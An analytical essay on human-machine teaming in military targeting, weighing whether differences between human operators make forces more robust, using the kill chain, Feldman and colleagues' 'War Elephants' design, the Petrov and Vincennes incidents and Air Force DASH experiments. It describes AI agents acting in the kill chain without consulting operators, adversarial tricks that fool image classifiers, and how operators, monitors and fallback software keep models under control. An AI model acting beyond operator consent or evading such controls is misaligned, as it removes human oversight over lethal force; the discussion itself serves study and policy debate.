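# Human variability and machine autonomy in military teams: when differences between people make a force more robust, and how to design teams around them

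## What human-machine teaming means in military systems

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share a task and depend on each other's output. Armed forces use it, or plan to, for watching large areas, sorting intelligence, planning operations, defending ships and striking targets. The machine may be a drone or just a program that ranks a list. Interest has grown because sensors produce more data than staffs can read, and armies want more drones than they have people to fly. But Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) point out in *What, Why and When?* that military AI is still prone to surprising failures, and that machines that kill with nobody in charge remain hard to accept. People therefore remain part of these systems for now, and the debate is about what their role should be.

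The argument is urgent because speed matters in combat. Military writers often describe combat as a race in which each side tries to finish its decision cycle before the other. They use the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model by the American colonel John Boyd. Machines shorten this cycle, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a "fundamental tension" between that speed and the need for human control inside the cycle.

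### What counts as a team

Most military uses of the word "team" describe something less than the word implies. In a 2018 concept note, the British Ministry of Defence described teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. Rickli and colleagues apply that description to a familiar case in which an operator flies a drone whose software recognises targets, the location goes to an artillery unit, and the guns destroy the target. The case fits the British description but not the stricter definition they prefer, under which team members share a picture of the situation, communicate in both directions and change roles as the work goes on.

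Civilian researchers also use "team" to describe very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) identifies five distinct kinds of team across 54 experiments on human-AI teams. Two of the set-ups it cites have almost nothing in common except an AI. In one, a person and a facial-recognition system decide who may enter a building, and in the other, two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission.

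The looser sense is enough for questions about reliability. When a gunner fires on coordinates that software produced, any error in them becomes the gunner's error, whether or not the software counts as a teammate. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a more ambitious US military vision, in which machines anticipate what their human partners intend and adapt to them. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) states that an AI system, unlike a human partner, cannot be entirely responsible for what the team decides.

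### One target, from detection to strike

US forces divide a strike on a fleeting or unexpected target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers call such a sequence a kill chain. The latest public account is the US Department of Defense's joint targeting manual (2018); the Pentagon has not released the newer editions. Suppose the target is a truck that is under some trees and may carry a missile launcher.

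Finding the truck means noticing something that needs a closer look. A drone's camera sweeps the area, recognition software draws a box around a shape, and an analyst looks at the box. The analyst may nominate the truck as a potential target, discard it, place it on the no-strike list, or keep the sensors on it because nobody can tell yet what it is.

Fixing a target means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and estimating how long it will stay within reach. Software can help a great deal here because the evidence comes from several sensors with conflicting readings. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a radar that puts a vehicle's speed at 45 mph while a camera tracker puts it at 38 mph. An agent built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, here given tools and a goal) could infer that both sensors have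 picked up the same vehicle from different angles and with different delays. Older systems need hand-written rules for each such pair of sensors. In both cases, the software determines whether the readings show one vehicle or two before the analyst sees the screen.

Tracking keeps a sensor on the truck. If the sensors lose the truck, the staff will probably have to fix its position again and may have to find it again. Lattice, battle-management software from the American company Anduril, can recommend sending a drone when the incoming data is poor. The agents that Davidovic describes could send the drone without consulting the operator again.

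Someone decides whether to strike only at the fourth step, which is confusingly also called "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and clear friendly forces out of the way. Then a person with the authority approves or refuses the strike. Software can draft the options and run many of the checks, which is attractive because the many requirements make this step slow.

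The crew or the weapon must receive the order to engage, and checks on the truck's identity continue in case something has changed. Software may steer the weapon on its final approach. Assessment comes last. People, with help from sensors, judge whether the weapon hit and what damage it did, and the staff may recommend a second strike.

Approval comes fourth in this sequence, and the person who gives it works from what the first three steps passed on, so they never see a vehicle that the recognition software missed. Davidovic goes further and argues that where agents choose which data to seek and how to read it, human judgement in that part of the chain becomes ineffectual, even if a person still approves the strike. She grants that it is unclear how far such uses have gone in practice, and she knows of no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core. In June 2026,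 however, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much a machine may do without a person. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot strike until the person consents. Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track a target by itself, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts this from a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

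A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts unless the person stops it. Aegis, the air- and missile-defence system on US warships, can work this way against attacks that arrive too fast for the crew to approve each shot. People exercise much of their judgement beforehand. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how, before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can then activate.

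A person is *out of the loop* when the machine chooses and attacks its target without human involvement after launch. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters this way in the early 1990s. A transmitter is easy to pick out because its signal reveals its position. Picking out a truck among other trucks is much harder, and only recent weapons attempt it.

The same hardware can be used in more than one of these arrangements. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator on the loop, while users reportedly keep the operator in the loop. A force that owns such a drone can reduce human control by changing its procedures, with no new engineering, and success in the field gives it a reason to do so. Feldman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that effective systems would push people from deciding to supervising, then to holding a kill switch, and finally to only reconstructing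 afterwards what the machines had done.

American doctrine has begun to allow for that movement. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without publishing them, and NDTV quotes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders remain responsible under the new text. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is true of current practice but hard to reconcile with the future systems, because a person who monitors a system is on the loop rather than in it.

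This vocabulary was developed for weapons and fits other software poorly. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons describes them as systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A decision-support system ranks targets, options or warnings but fires nothing itself, and a person formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees; newer ones, including the Pentagon's Maven system for flagging objects in surveillance footage, learn patterns from large volumes of data. Decision-support systems belong mainly to the observing and orienting parts of Boyd's cycle.

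The difference between autonomous weapons and decision support matters because they fail in different ways. An autonomous weapon can strike something that no person chose, while a person using decision support always makes the choice but may have only bad options to choose from. Rules for weapons may also miss software that doesn't fire them. For instance, according to Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon's categories would classify AI agents that propose courses of action, which are military plans that match forces, timing and routes to an aim.

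### Variability and robustness

Human variability, or idiosyncrasy, has two forms. The first is the difference in judgement between people who face the same case. Six analysts who see the same picture of the truck may put the chance that it carries a launcher anywhere from 30% to 80%. The second is the difference in one person's judgement from one occasion to the next. An analyst who says 60% at the start of a shift may say 45% near dawn when looking at the same picture.

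Variation between people and variation within one person have different causes, and a commander can do different things about them. People differ in training, experience, temperament and trust in machines. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans. Two officers who read the same recommendation may therefore give it very different weight. These differences are fairly stable, so a unit can recruit for them and learn who tends to be cautious. Variation within one person comes from things like fatigue or the preceding case, and units do not recruit for it.

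Neither form of variability is the same as error. If all six analysts say 80% and the truck is carrying milk, their estimates don't vary, but they are all badly wrong.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions differ from those planned for, or when an opponent tries to cause failure. It is easy to confuse with average accuracy, which is the share of cases a system gets right over some particular mix of cases. Take two systems. System A is right 95% of the time in expected conditions and 40% of the time in new ones. System B scores 88% and 80%. Which is more accurate depends on how often new conditions turn up:

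| Share of cases in new conditions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

If *p* is the share of new cases, A scores 95 − 55*p* and B scores 88 − 8*p*. The two scores are equal when *p* is 7/47, or about 15%. Below that, A is better on average, and when every case is of an expected kind, B makes 120 mistakes per thousand cases where A makes 50. B is better above 15% because A's score drops much faster as *p* rises.

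An ordinary test samples the expected conditions, so it favours A. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) makes this point about image classifiers, which can be very accurate on curated pictures but struggle with photographs that are blurred, badly lit or cluttered. Konaev and colleagues give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians well in simulation but did poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as jaywalkers.

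On the road, *p* depends on weather and chance, but in war the enemy can also influence it. An enemy who discovers what defeats system A will produce those conditions as often as possible. Small changes can be enough. Researchers altered pixels in a picture of a turtle, invisibly to the human eye, and an algorithm identified it as a gun. Against such an enemy, the bottom row of the table may be a better guide than the top one.

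### Substitution and complementation

A force can divide work between software and a trained crew by substitution or complementation, terms that come from Feldman and colleagues. Substitution gives a task to whichever component, human or machine, is best at it alone. Complementation aims to combine the two so that each covers the other's weaknesses. Feldman and colleagues object that substitution is brittle, because a force that picks one component takes on all of its weaknesses with no other component to cover them.

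Suppose 20% of cases are new. On the figures above, the software alone gets 84% right and the crew alone gets 86.4%. With complementation, where the software handles every expected case and the crew handles every new one, the pair would get 92%. That requires something or someone to recognise which cases are new. If the sorting were no better than chance, the pair would get 85.2%, which is worse than leaving every case to the crew.

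So the value of a team depends heavily on the sorting. In the 2024 proposal, this is the job of "AI operators", specialists who watch how the models behave and swap or switch off one that is performing poorly, while other soldiers supervise the weapons. The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that people hold up better than software when conditions change, and much of the disagreement over teaming is about whether the evidence supports this.

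### Three views of the human role

One view holds that differences between people make a force adaptable and hard to defeat. An opponent who finds a flaw in a model still has to get past operators whose judgments differ from the model's outputs and from one another's.

A second view is that those differences are mostly error, since two people who give different answers to the same case cannot both be right. On this view, machines should lead wherever they are more accurate, and people should set the goals, test the systems and otherwise not intervene.

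The third view is that people must stay involved because someone has to answer for the use of force, and a machine cannot. Its standard is meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and influence a weapon's use as well as approve it. This standard would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people.

All three can accept that commanders remain responsible for a system's decisions, as American doctrine requires, but they disagree about what people should therefore do within the system.

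## The case that human variability makes a force adaptable

Two papers by Feldman and colleagues together contain the strongest version of the view that differences between people make a force hard to defeat. In 2019, they warned against weapons that all run the same software. In *War Elephants* (2024), they proposed a remedy, which is to put people of different backgrounds in charge of a range of different models. Harry Dreany, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, but the paper gives the authors' own views, not official policy.

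### One exploit, ninety drones

Every copy of a program has the same flaws. Suppose an army trains one model to recognise vehicles and installs it in 90 drones. If the enemy finds a paint pattern that makes the model mistake a truck for a shed, the pattern will work against all 90. The soldiers who supervise the drones often cannot change the model, so they have to attack the truck some other way, which may be riskier. Feldman and colleagues (2019) call this kind of monoculture (reliance on one model or on near-identical ones) a "predictable single point of failure".

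An enemy may be able to find a drone's weaknesses without capturing one. Large models are expensive to train, so a developer may take a public model and retrain it on a smaller set of military images, which is called transfer learning. This changes only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the original are likely to remain. An opponent can download the public model and search it for these weaknesses. Some are cheap to exploit. For example, researchers have fooled an image classifier by having a person wear a printed picture.

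The market for AI makes monoculture more likely. There is often only one "best" model for a given set of data, and developers compete on performance rather than on how well a model keeps working after an enemy has studied it.

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them, because conditions differ from their training, and retraining takes too long to help during a battle. Someone has to notice the failure and switch to something else, and people with different backgrounds may notice different failures. A former artillery observer might notice that the drones keep missing vehicles parked against walls, while a radar technician might notice that they go wrong whenever a particular transmitter is on. Feldman and colleagues want operators with varied backgrounds because they expect such people to bring different insights to a problem, and because a trick that works for one operator can spread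 to the rest.

If the 90 drones instead run three models that differ in design or training data, with 30 drones to each, the paint hides the truck from 30 drones, and an operator who notices can load one of the other models. No single discovery stops the whole force, so the enemy has to prepare for three models, for switches between them, and for operators who won't all react in the same way. The 2024 paper adds that an opponent relying on AI alone may struggle to make sense of such a force in time.

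The reasoning about copies is hard to dispute, but it supports varied models more directly than varied people. In 2019 Feldman and colleagues themselves suggested software that evolves different networks for the same task, which would provide redundancy without extra staff. The 2024 paper compares a brittle force, with one model and no operators, to a resilient force with several models and several operators. Because the models and operators both change, the comparison cannot show how much the operators add. If the models' mistakes differ enough, the models alone might provide most of the benefit.

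The claim that multiple options "reduce the attack surface" holds against an enemy who wants to stop every drone. But an enemy who wants to turn just one drone against its own side has more chances to succeed when there are more models to try. Suppose a given trick has a 20% chance of working on any one model, independently of the others. With three models, the chance that it works on all of them is 0.8%, but the chance that it works on at least one is about 49%.

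### Fighters, operators and stand-ins

In the brittle force, one soldier supervises three weapons and must handle anything that goes wrong. In the 2024 design, AI operators manage the models, so the fighters are free to supervise the weapons and think about the mission.

The operators' screens would show which parts of an image a model is responding to and how active the layers of its network are. The authors consider a model healthy if its behavior is complex, meaning neither too simple nor chaotic. Ideally, several models run at once so that operators can compare their outputs. An operator who sees a problem can swap the model, change to conventional rule-based software or turn the AI off. The models may also behave differently, with one trained to avoid contact with the enemy and another to seek it. Operators are accountable for whether the models in use are effective and proportionate,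 and must shut the AI down if none is suitable.

All of this requires a working radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. Feldman and colleagues therefore add a program that learns by watching the operators in simulations and live training, much as self-driving car companies use software that shadows a human driver. While the link works, the program monitors the weapon's AI and can alert the operators to behaviour that seems to break the rules of engagement. When the link fails, the program takes over the operators' job.

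This stand-in may also drift from its task, so a further layer of ordinary software with fixed rules takes control if the AI behaves oddly or has gone too long without supervision. This software may withdraw the weapon from the battle when information is ambiguous or contradictory. If the same anomaly appears in a large share of the models, the weapons must stop fighting immediately.

The fighters are still on the loop in this design, even though the paper criticises systems in which a person waits to take over from a misbehaving machine. The design adds useful human judgement about which model to trust, but this differs from judging whether to hit a particular truck.

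### What the elephants are meant to show

The paper's title refers to its recurring analogy between intelligent weapons and the war elephants of ancient armies. The elephants could act on their own, were dangerous to both sides and needed long training. A mahout, a handler who knew the animal well, steered each one. Feldman and colleagues credit King Pyrrhus of Epirus with separating the mahout's work from that of the soldiers, who fought from a tower on the elephant's back. They compare the AI operator to the mahout and use this history to argue that people can keep appropriate control of an intelligent weapon if specialists manage it.

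The elephants' failures matter as much to the analogy as their successes. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the townspeople covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them among his elephants, which panicked and fled. This corresponds to a model encountering a situation outside its training. According to the paper, Darius's elephants lost their mahouts in a crush in 331 BC and lashed out in all directions, as a drone swarm might after losing communications. In 1023 saboteurs drugged the water of elephants belonging to Mahmud, the founder of the Ghaznavid empire, and the animals rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered them killed, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover.

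These stories are decent evidence for having handlers, but much weaker evidence for having handlers who differ from one another. The elephants at Megara were not identical and each had its own mahout, yet they fled from the same pigs. Antigonus's remedy was also a form of training, as he afterwards had pigs housed with his elephants. A modern army could conclude that it should retrain its models without hiring anyone.

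Neither paper reports an experiment. The 2024 paper cites a chapter in a handbook on legal technology for the claim that people and machines together outperform either alone. The view therefore depends heavily on examples, and there is a better one than the elephants.

### The officer who disbelieved the computer

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. It changed its alert from "launch" to "missile strike" and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov's instructions, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), were to rely on the computer's readout, but he reported a false alarm.

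He had reasons, several of which Podvig (2025) lists in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, and a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were common. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

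Petrov's background is important to the variability view. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed that anyone else on that shift would have raised the alarm. If he was right, what was reported up the chain of command depended on which officer was on duty.

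Podvig thinks the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors, exaggerates the danger. The alarm apparently went up the whole chain automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching anything. On a warning alone, the General Staff would at most have sent a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order later. In an earlier post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig counted at least three layers of assessment above Petrov and was certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. He still considered Petrov's decision commendable, since the algorithm was wrong and Petrov could not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

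A less famous incident is harder to reconcile with the variability view. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it, so the centre that differed from the rest was wrong. Suspicion of the equipment, which almost everyone shared, protected the Soviet Union. Podvig reports that operators widely regarded the warning systems as unreliable.

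Both incidents support keeping people who can disagree with a machine because they know things it does not. Only Petrov's opinion of his colleagues suggests that differences *between* the people mattered. But if most of the team would have confirmed a false alarm, the Soviet Union was lucky that Petrov was on duty. When one person fills a post at a time, variety means that the wrong person will be on duty some nights. To rely less on luck, a force has to combine several people's judgements, and whether that helps depends on how their errors are related.

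### Whether the variety would last

Under the 2024 design, the enemy can remove the varied operators whenever it chooses by jamming the link. How much of their variety remains then depends on how the stand-in program learned. If developers pool the records of twenty operators and train one program on them, it may well learn what most operators do in each situation and lose the one in twenty who would have objected. If the developers then copy that program to every drone, the force is a monoculture again, and the enemy has only one program to fool. The stand-in has also learned from situations the operators have already met or rehearsed, while people were included to deal with new ones.

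In their 2019 paper, Feldman and colleagues suggested that known individuals, whom they call mentors, should train a system during a deployment so that users could trace its rankings back to a particular person. This might help, because twenty stand-ins, each with its own mentor, would probably preserve more of the operators' differences than one stand-in trained on everybody. The 2024 paper does not specify which kind of stand-in it means.

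The rule-based fallback also has a drawback, because an enemy who learns that the drones withdraw when they lose contact can drive them off by jamming. Feldman and colleagues defend withdrawal as a commitment to ethical warfare, and it is a sensible way to protect civilians from a weapon that nobody can supervise, but it does not make the force more robust.

Competition may end the human role even when the link works. In 2019 Feldman and colleagues compared battle to unarmed combat, in which opponents first size each other up and then strike by trained reflex. They thought people might keep doing the sizing up while machines did the striking, but expected the human role to disappear as AI became better at reflection, because the fight would be too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

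They also doubted that people who stayed would contribute much. In their example, a large, slow aircraft that identifies itself as civilian seems to be making a hostile approach, and the enemy has faked such signals before. The system gives the operator a ranked list of options. If the top option is right often enough, the operator starts choosing it automatically and becomes a "rubber stamp". If ten operators from different backgrounds all do this, their differences no longer affect the decision.

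The 2019 paper therefore concluded that only a treaty could stop the slide towards full automation. It argued that lethal autonomous weapons should not enter service until they could outperform teams of people and machines, including in ethical choices, and ended by suggesting that regulation and prohibition might be the better answer.

The 2024 design partly answers these worries, because choosing a model is slower work than approving a shot. It assumes that people may not keep up with the weapons but can still judge a system's overall behaviour. That is plausible when the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, but much less so for a ship with seconds to stop a missile, where any choice of model has to come before the attack.

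### What happened to the chess teams

Feldman and colleagues (2024) take their model of a human-machine team partly from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program during the game. These pairs of player and program became known as centaurs, and the paper describes them as playing at "extraordinarily high levels".

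For some years, teams of people and chess engines, known as centaurs, played better than either grandmasters or engines alone. In 2005, amateurs skilled with chess software finished ahead of grandmasters to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. In 2017, an engine won a similar event, and the best centaur came third.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, provides more recent evidence. Its international federation allows engines, so its world championship is played by centaurs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd championship with two more wins than losses, one of them from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth, before useful engines existed, with twelve more wins than losses. Strong events now regularly end without a single win. In the championship that finished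 in 2025, ten players shared the title.

Edwards's games also show what people used to add. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with an opening move that appeared to lose a piece. He found the idea himself and confirmed it with a computer. In the later world final, he needed 37 moves of manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn. He then saw that the next stage of his plan would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for a draw under the usual rules. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

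Draws do not prove that the human partner is useless, since nobody can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. But players with similar engines now get almost identical results, even though they still differ in style, experience and nationality.

A defender of the 2024 design can reply that chess has fixed rules, so an engine trains on the game it will play, while an enemy in war keeps changing how it fights. That is fair, but it also means that chess is not evidence for the design. Edwards won from positions that the engines of the day misjudged, and those wins stopped as the engines improved. An army that builds its teams around human operators would need to check, with each new generation of models, that the operators can still see things the models miss.

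## The case that human variability is mostly error and machines should lead

On the second view, armies tolerate differences between their operators only because they have had no better option. The case for letting machines lead instead is based on human lapses, fairness to the people a strike may kill, and speed.

### A backup that tires

Engineers often treat the person in a system as a failsafe who takes over when the automation fails. Amar Marathe of the US Army Research Laboratory criticised this habit in *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), the laboratory's account of a research programme that began in 2013. Designers rely on people because they adapt well to changes in a task, but people also tire and lose attention, so even a skilled person may fail just when they have to take over. Marathe said that most designs gave people a central role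 but ignored this variability, and so neither made full use of people at their best nor offset their failures.

His team proposed the Privileged Sensing Framework, which treats the person as "a special class of sensor" rather than the final judge of everything. A system built on the framework monitors the operator and gives their input more or less weight depending on their current state, the task and the goal.

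Suppose an analyst is right 90% of the time in the first half of a shift and 70% in the second, while the software is right 80% of the time throughout. The team will be right 80% of the time whether the analyst or the software always makes the final decision. A system that follows the analyst in the first half and the software in the second would be right 85% of the time. As with sorting new cases from expected ones, the gain disappears if the system cannot detect when the analyst is tired.

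*The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018) tested the idea in simulations, and the laboratory reports that the approach significantly improved joint performance. Marathe expected it would take about 20 years to develop a version that works across many kinds of tasks.

The framework only partly supports machine leadership. In the example, the software should not lead during the first half of the shift. The laboratory says that the person remains the "central authority", although the system can detect and counteract decisions that would end in catastrophe. These aims are hard to reconcile, because an officer whose judgement the system can discount has authority only some of the time. Still, Marathe's criticism applies to any design that permanently gives one side the final decision, including the machine.

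### What the crew of the *Vincennes* believed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending to attack, but the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing throughout. Navy medical experts told the official investigation that stress and "scenario fulfillment" might have played a major role, meaning that crew members unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected (quoted in Dotterway, 1992, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*).

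This seems to be the reverse of the Petrov case, since the machine had the right data and the people got it wrong. In at least one clear example, an operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at the same airport, and attributed it to the airliner taking off (Cox, 2018, *The Fog of War*).

The report that the aircraft was descending may have a different explanation. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner as track 4474. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, reported the same aircraft as track 4131, and Aegis merged the two records under 4131 without alerting anyone. The number 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending towards its carrier. When Captain Will Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he received an accurate answer about the jet instead of the airliner.

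Dotterway found support for this in the ship's recorded data. About two minutes before the missiles hit, a console operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds and saw data for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 was then about 20 miles away, flying at 360 knots. She concluded that the failure to tell the two aircraft apart mattered more than stress. If so, the crew were partly reading accurate data correctly, but the software had changed which aircraft the number referred to.

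Nobody can say whether a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner. The steady climb and civilian identification code were evidence of an innocent flight. But the aircraft had also left an airfield that military jets used, was approaching the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The result would have depended on how programmers had weighted such evidence years earlier.

Commander David Carlson of the nearby *Sides* noticed that the aircraft was climbing and gave off no radar emissions typical of an F-14, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on, because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had the better picture. On the first view, this difference between the two captains should have helped, but trust in the more advanced machine kept the correct judgement from reaching the captain who needed it.

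### Who is on shift

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgements in the same direction, and a standard formula separates the two. They object to noise because it makes judgements unfair as well as inaccurate. A prison sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. By the same reasoning, whether a family beside a target lives should not depend on which officer is on duty.

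The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply this rule. They asked 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The officers and the academics understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but neither group reached reasonable agreement on the answers. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

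Suppose a strike would probably kill five bystanders. If one officer accepts up to three deaths for such a target and another accepts up to ten, the bystanders' lives depend on which officer is on duty. A program would apply the same limit on every shift.

Someone would still have to choose the limit. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who co-wrote the study, said the researchers had hoped experts would help them find the number that converts military value into permitted civilian deaths, but the experts could not. A program trained on officers' past decisions would replace many answers with one, and nobody would know whether it was right. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It turns instead to virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who acts and is hard to write into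 software.

Fairness is therefore a good reason to set the limit once and hold every shift to it, but a commander can do that with a written order. The case for software is stronger for the estimate of five deaths, because officers may disagree about that too and, unlike the limit, it has a right answer.

### The step that sets the pace

Even people who never tired would decide more slowly than machines. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, argues that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing, but that the decision cycle still runs at human speed while a person makes the decision. An enemy that let machines decide would therefore be faster by orders of magnitude.

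The evidence in the piece comes mainly from computer security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. If attackers need only hours, a defender whose staff must review every repair may install repairs too late. The piece limits its argument to settings like this one. It accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence and logistics, and it treats lethal strikes as a harder case because nobody can undo them.

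### Plans by the thousand

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies and a military software team build planning tools and test them with military crews. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the series, says in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that average decision time fell sevenfold in the first experiment.

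In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, crews chose weapons for targets they had already identified. Developers watched them do this unaided and then built software to help. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave rough results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crew produced three in 16 minutes. But Claude said some of the ten would not have worked. For example, the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He expected that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

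The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. The other account's figures, ten options against three, do not match this, and neither account explains the difference. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of one company's solutions would need nearly 17 hours to review them. In practice, software would have to shorten the list first, so the officer would never see most of the options.

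If the officer gets a short list and takes two minutes to check it, the whole step takes about two minutes instead of 16, so most of the time can be saved without removing the officer. But an enemy who needs eight seconds would still be 16 times faster. That difference could decide a fight against incoming missiles but would hardly matter for an airstrike planned for the next morning.

In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had the harder task of producing full courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to the Air Force's release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable.

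Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, qualified this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot parts of it. The company behind the best system had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The 97% partly reflects this human work, which a staff in a fast-moving battle may not have time to do.

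There are other reasons for caution. The 97% is the best system's score, while the 48% describes people in general, and the Air Force release gives no scores for the other systems. The simulation could not fully include weather, the cause of the software's mistake in Claude's example, so people added its effects by hand. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

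The result is still awkward for the first view, whose supporters want people in the system because people cope with new situations. Here, people did badly in a situation that was new to them. Supporters can reply that it was not new in the relevant sense, because the briefing contained the facts needed to solve the problems. A harder test would include something nobody had written down, such as an enemy weapon missing from the spreadsheets.

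### The missing comparison

The Air Force followed these experiments with a larger one, MASH, in May 2026, which connected three tools in a chain. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces to make a full plan. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Some of this gain may come from the team having had a week to get used to the work. Ohlund said afterwards in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way, but early trends showed much faster decisions.

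Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes another DASH held in July. ExecutiveGov reports that a Space Force officer led a joint crew and that researchers collected workload data, but it gives no figures for speed or quality.

Frost predicts that teams of people and machines will outperform either working alone. The public accounts of DASH and MASH report no test of this prediction. DASH-2 compared crews with and without software, and the published DASH-3 figures compare people's plans with machines' plans. Neither compares a team with the machine alone, and an army would need that comparison before deciding whether to keep the person. For now, studies that pool results from civilian experiments are a better guide.

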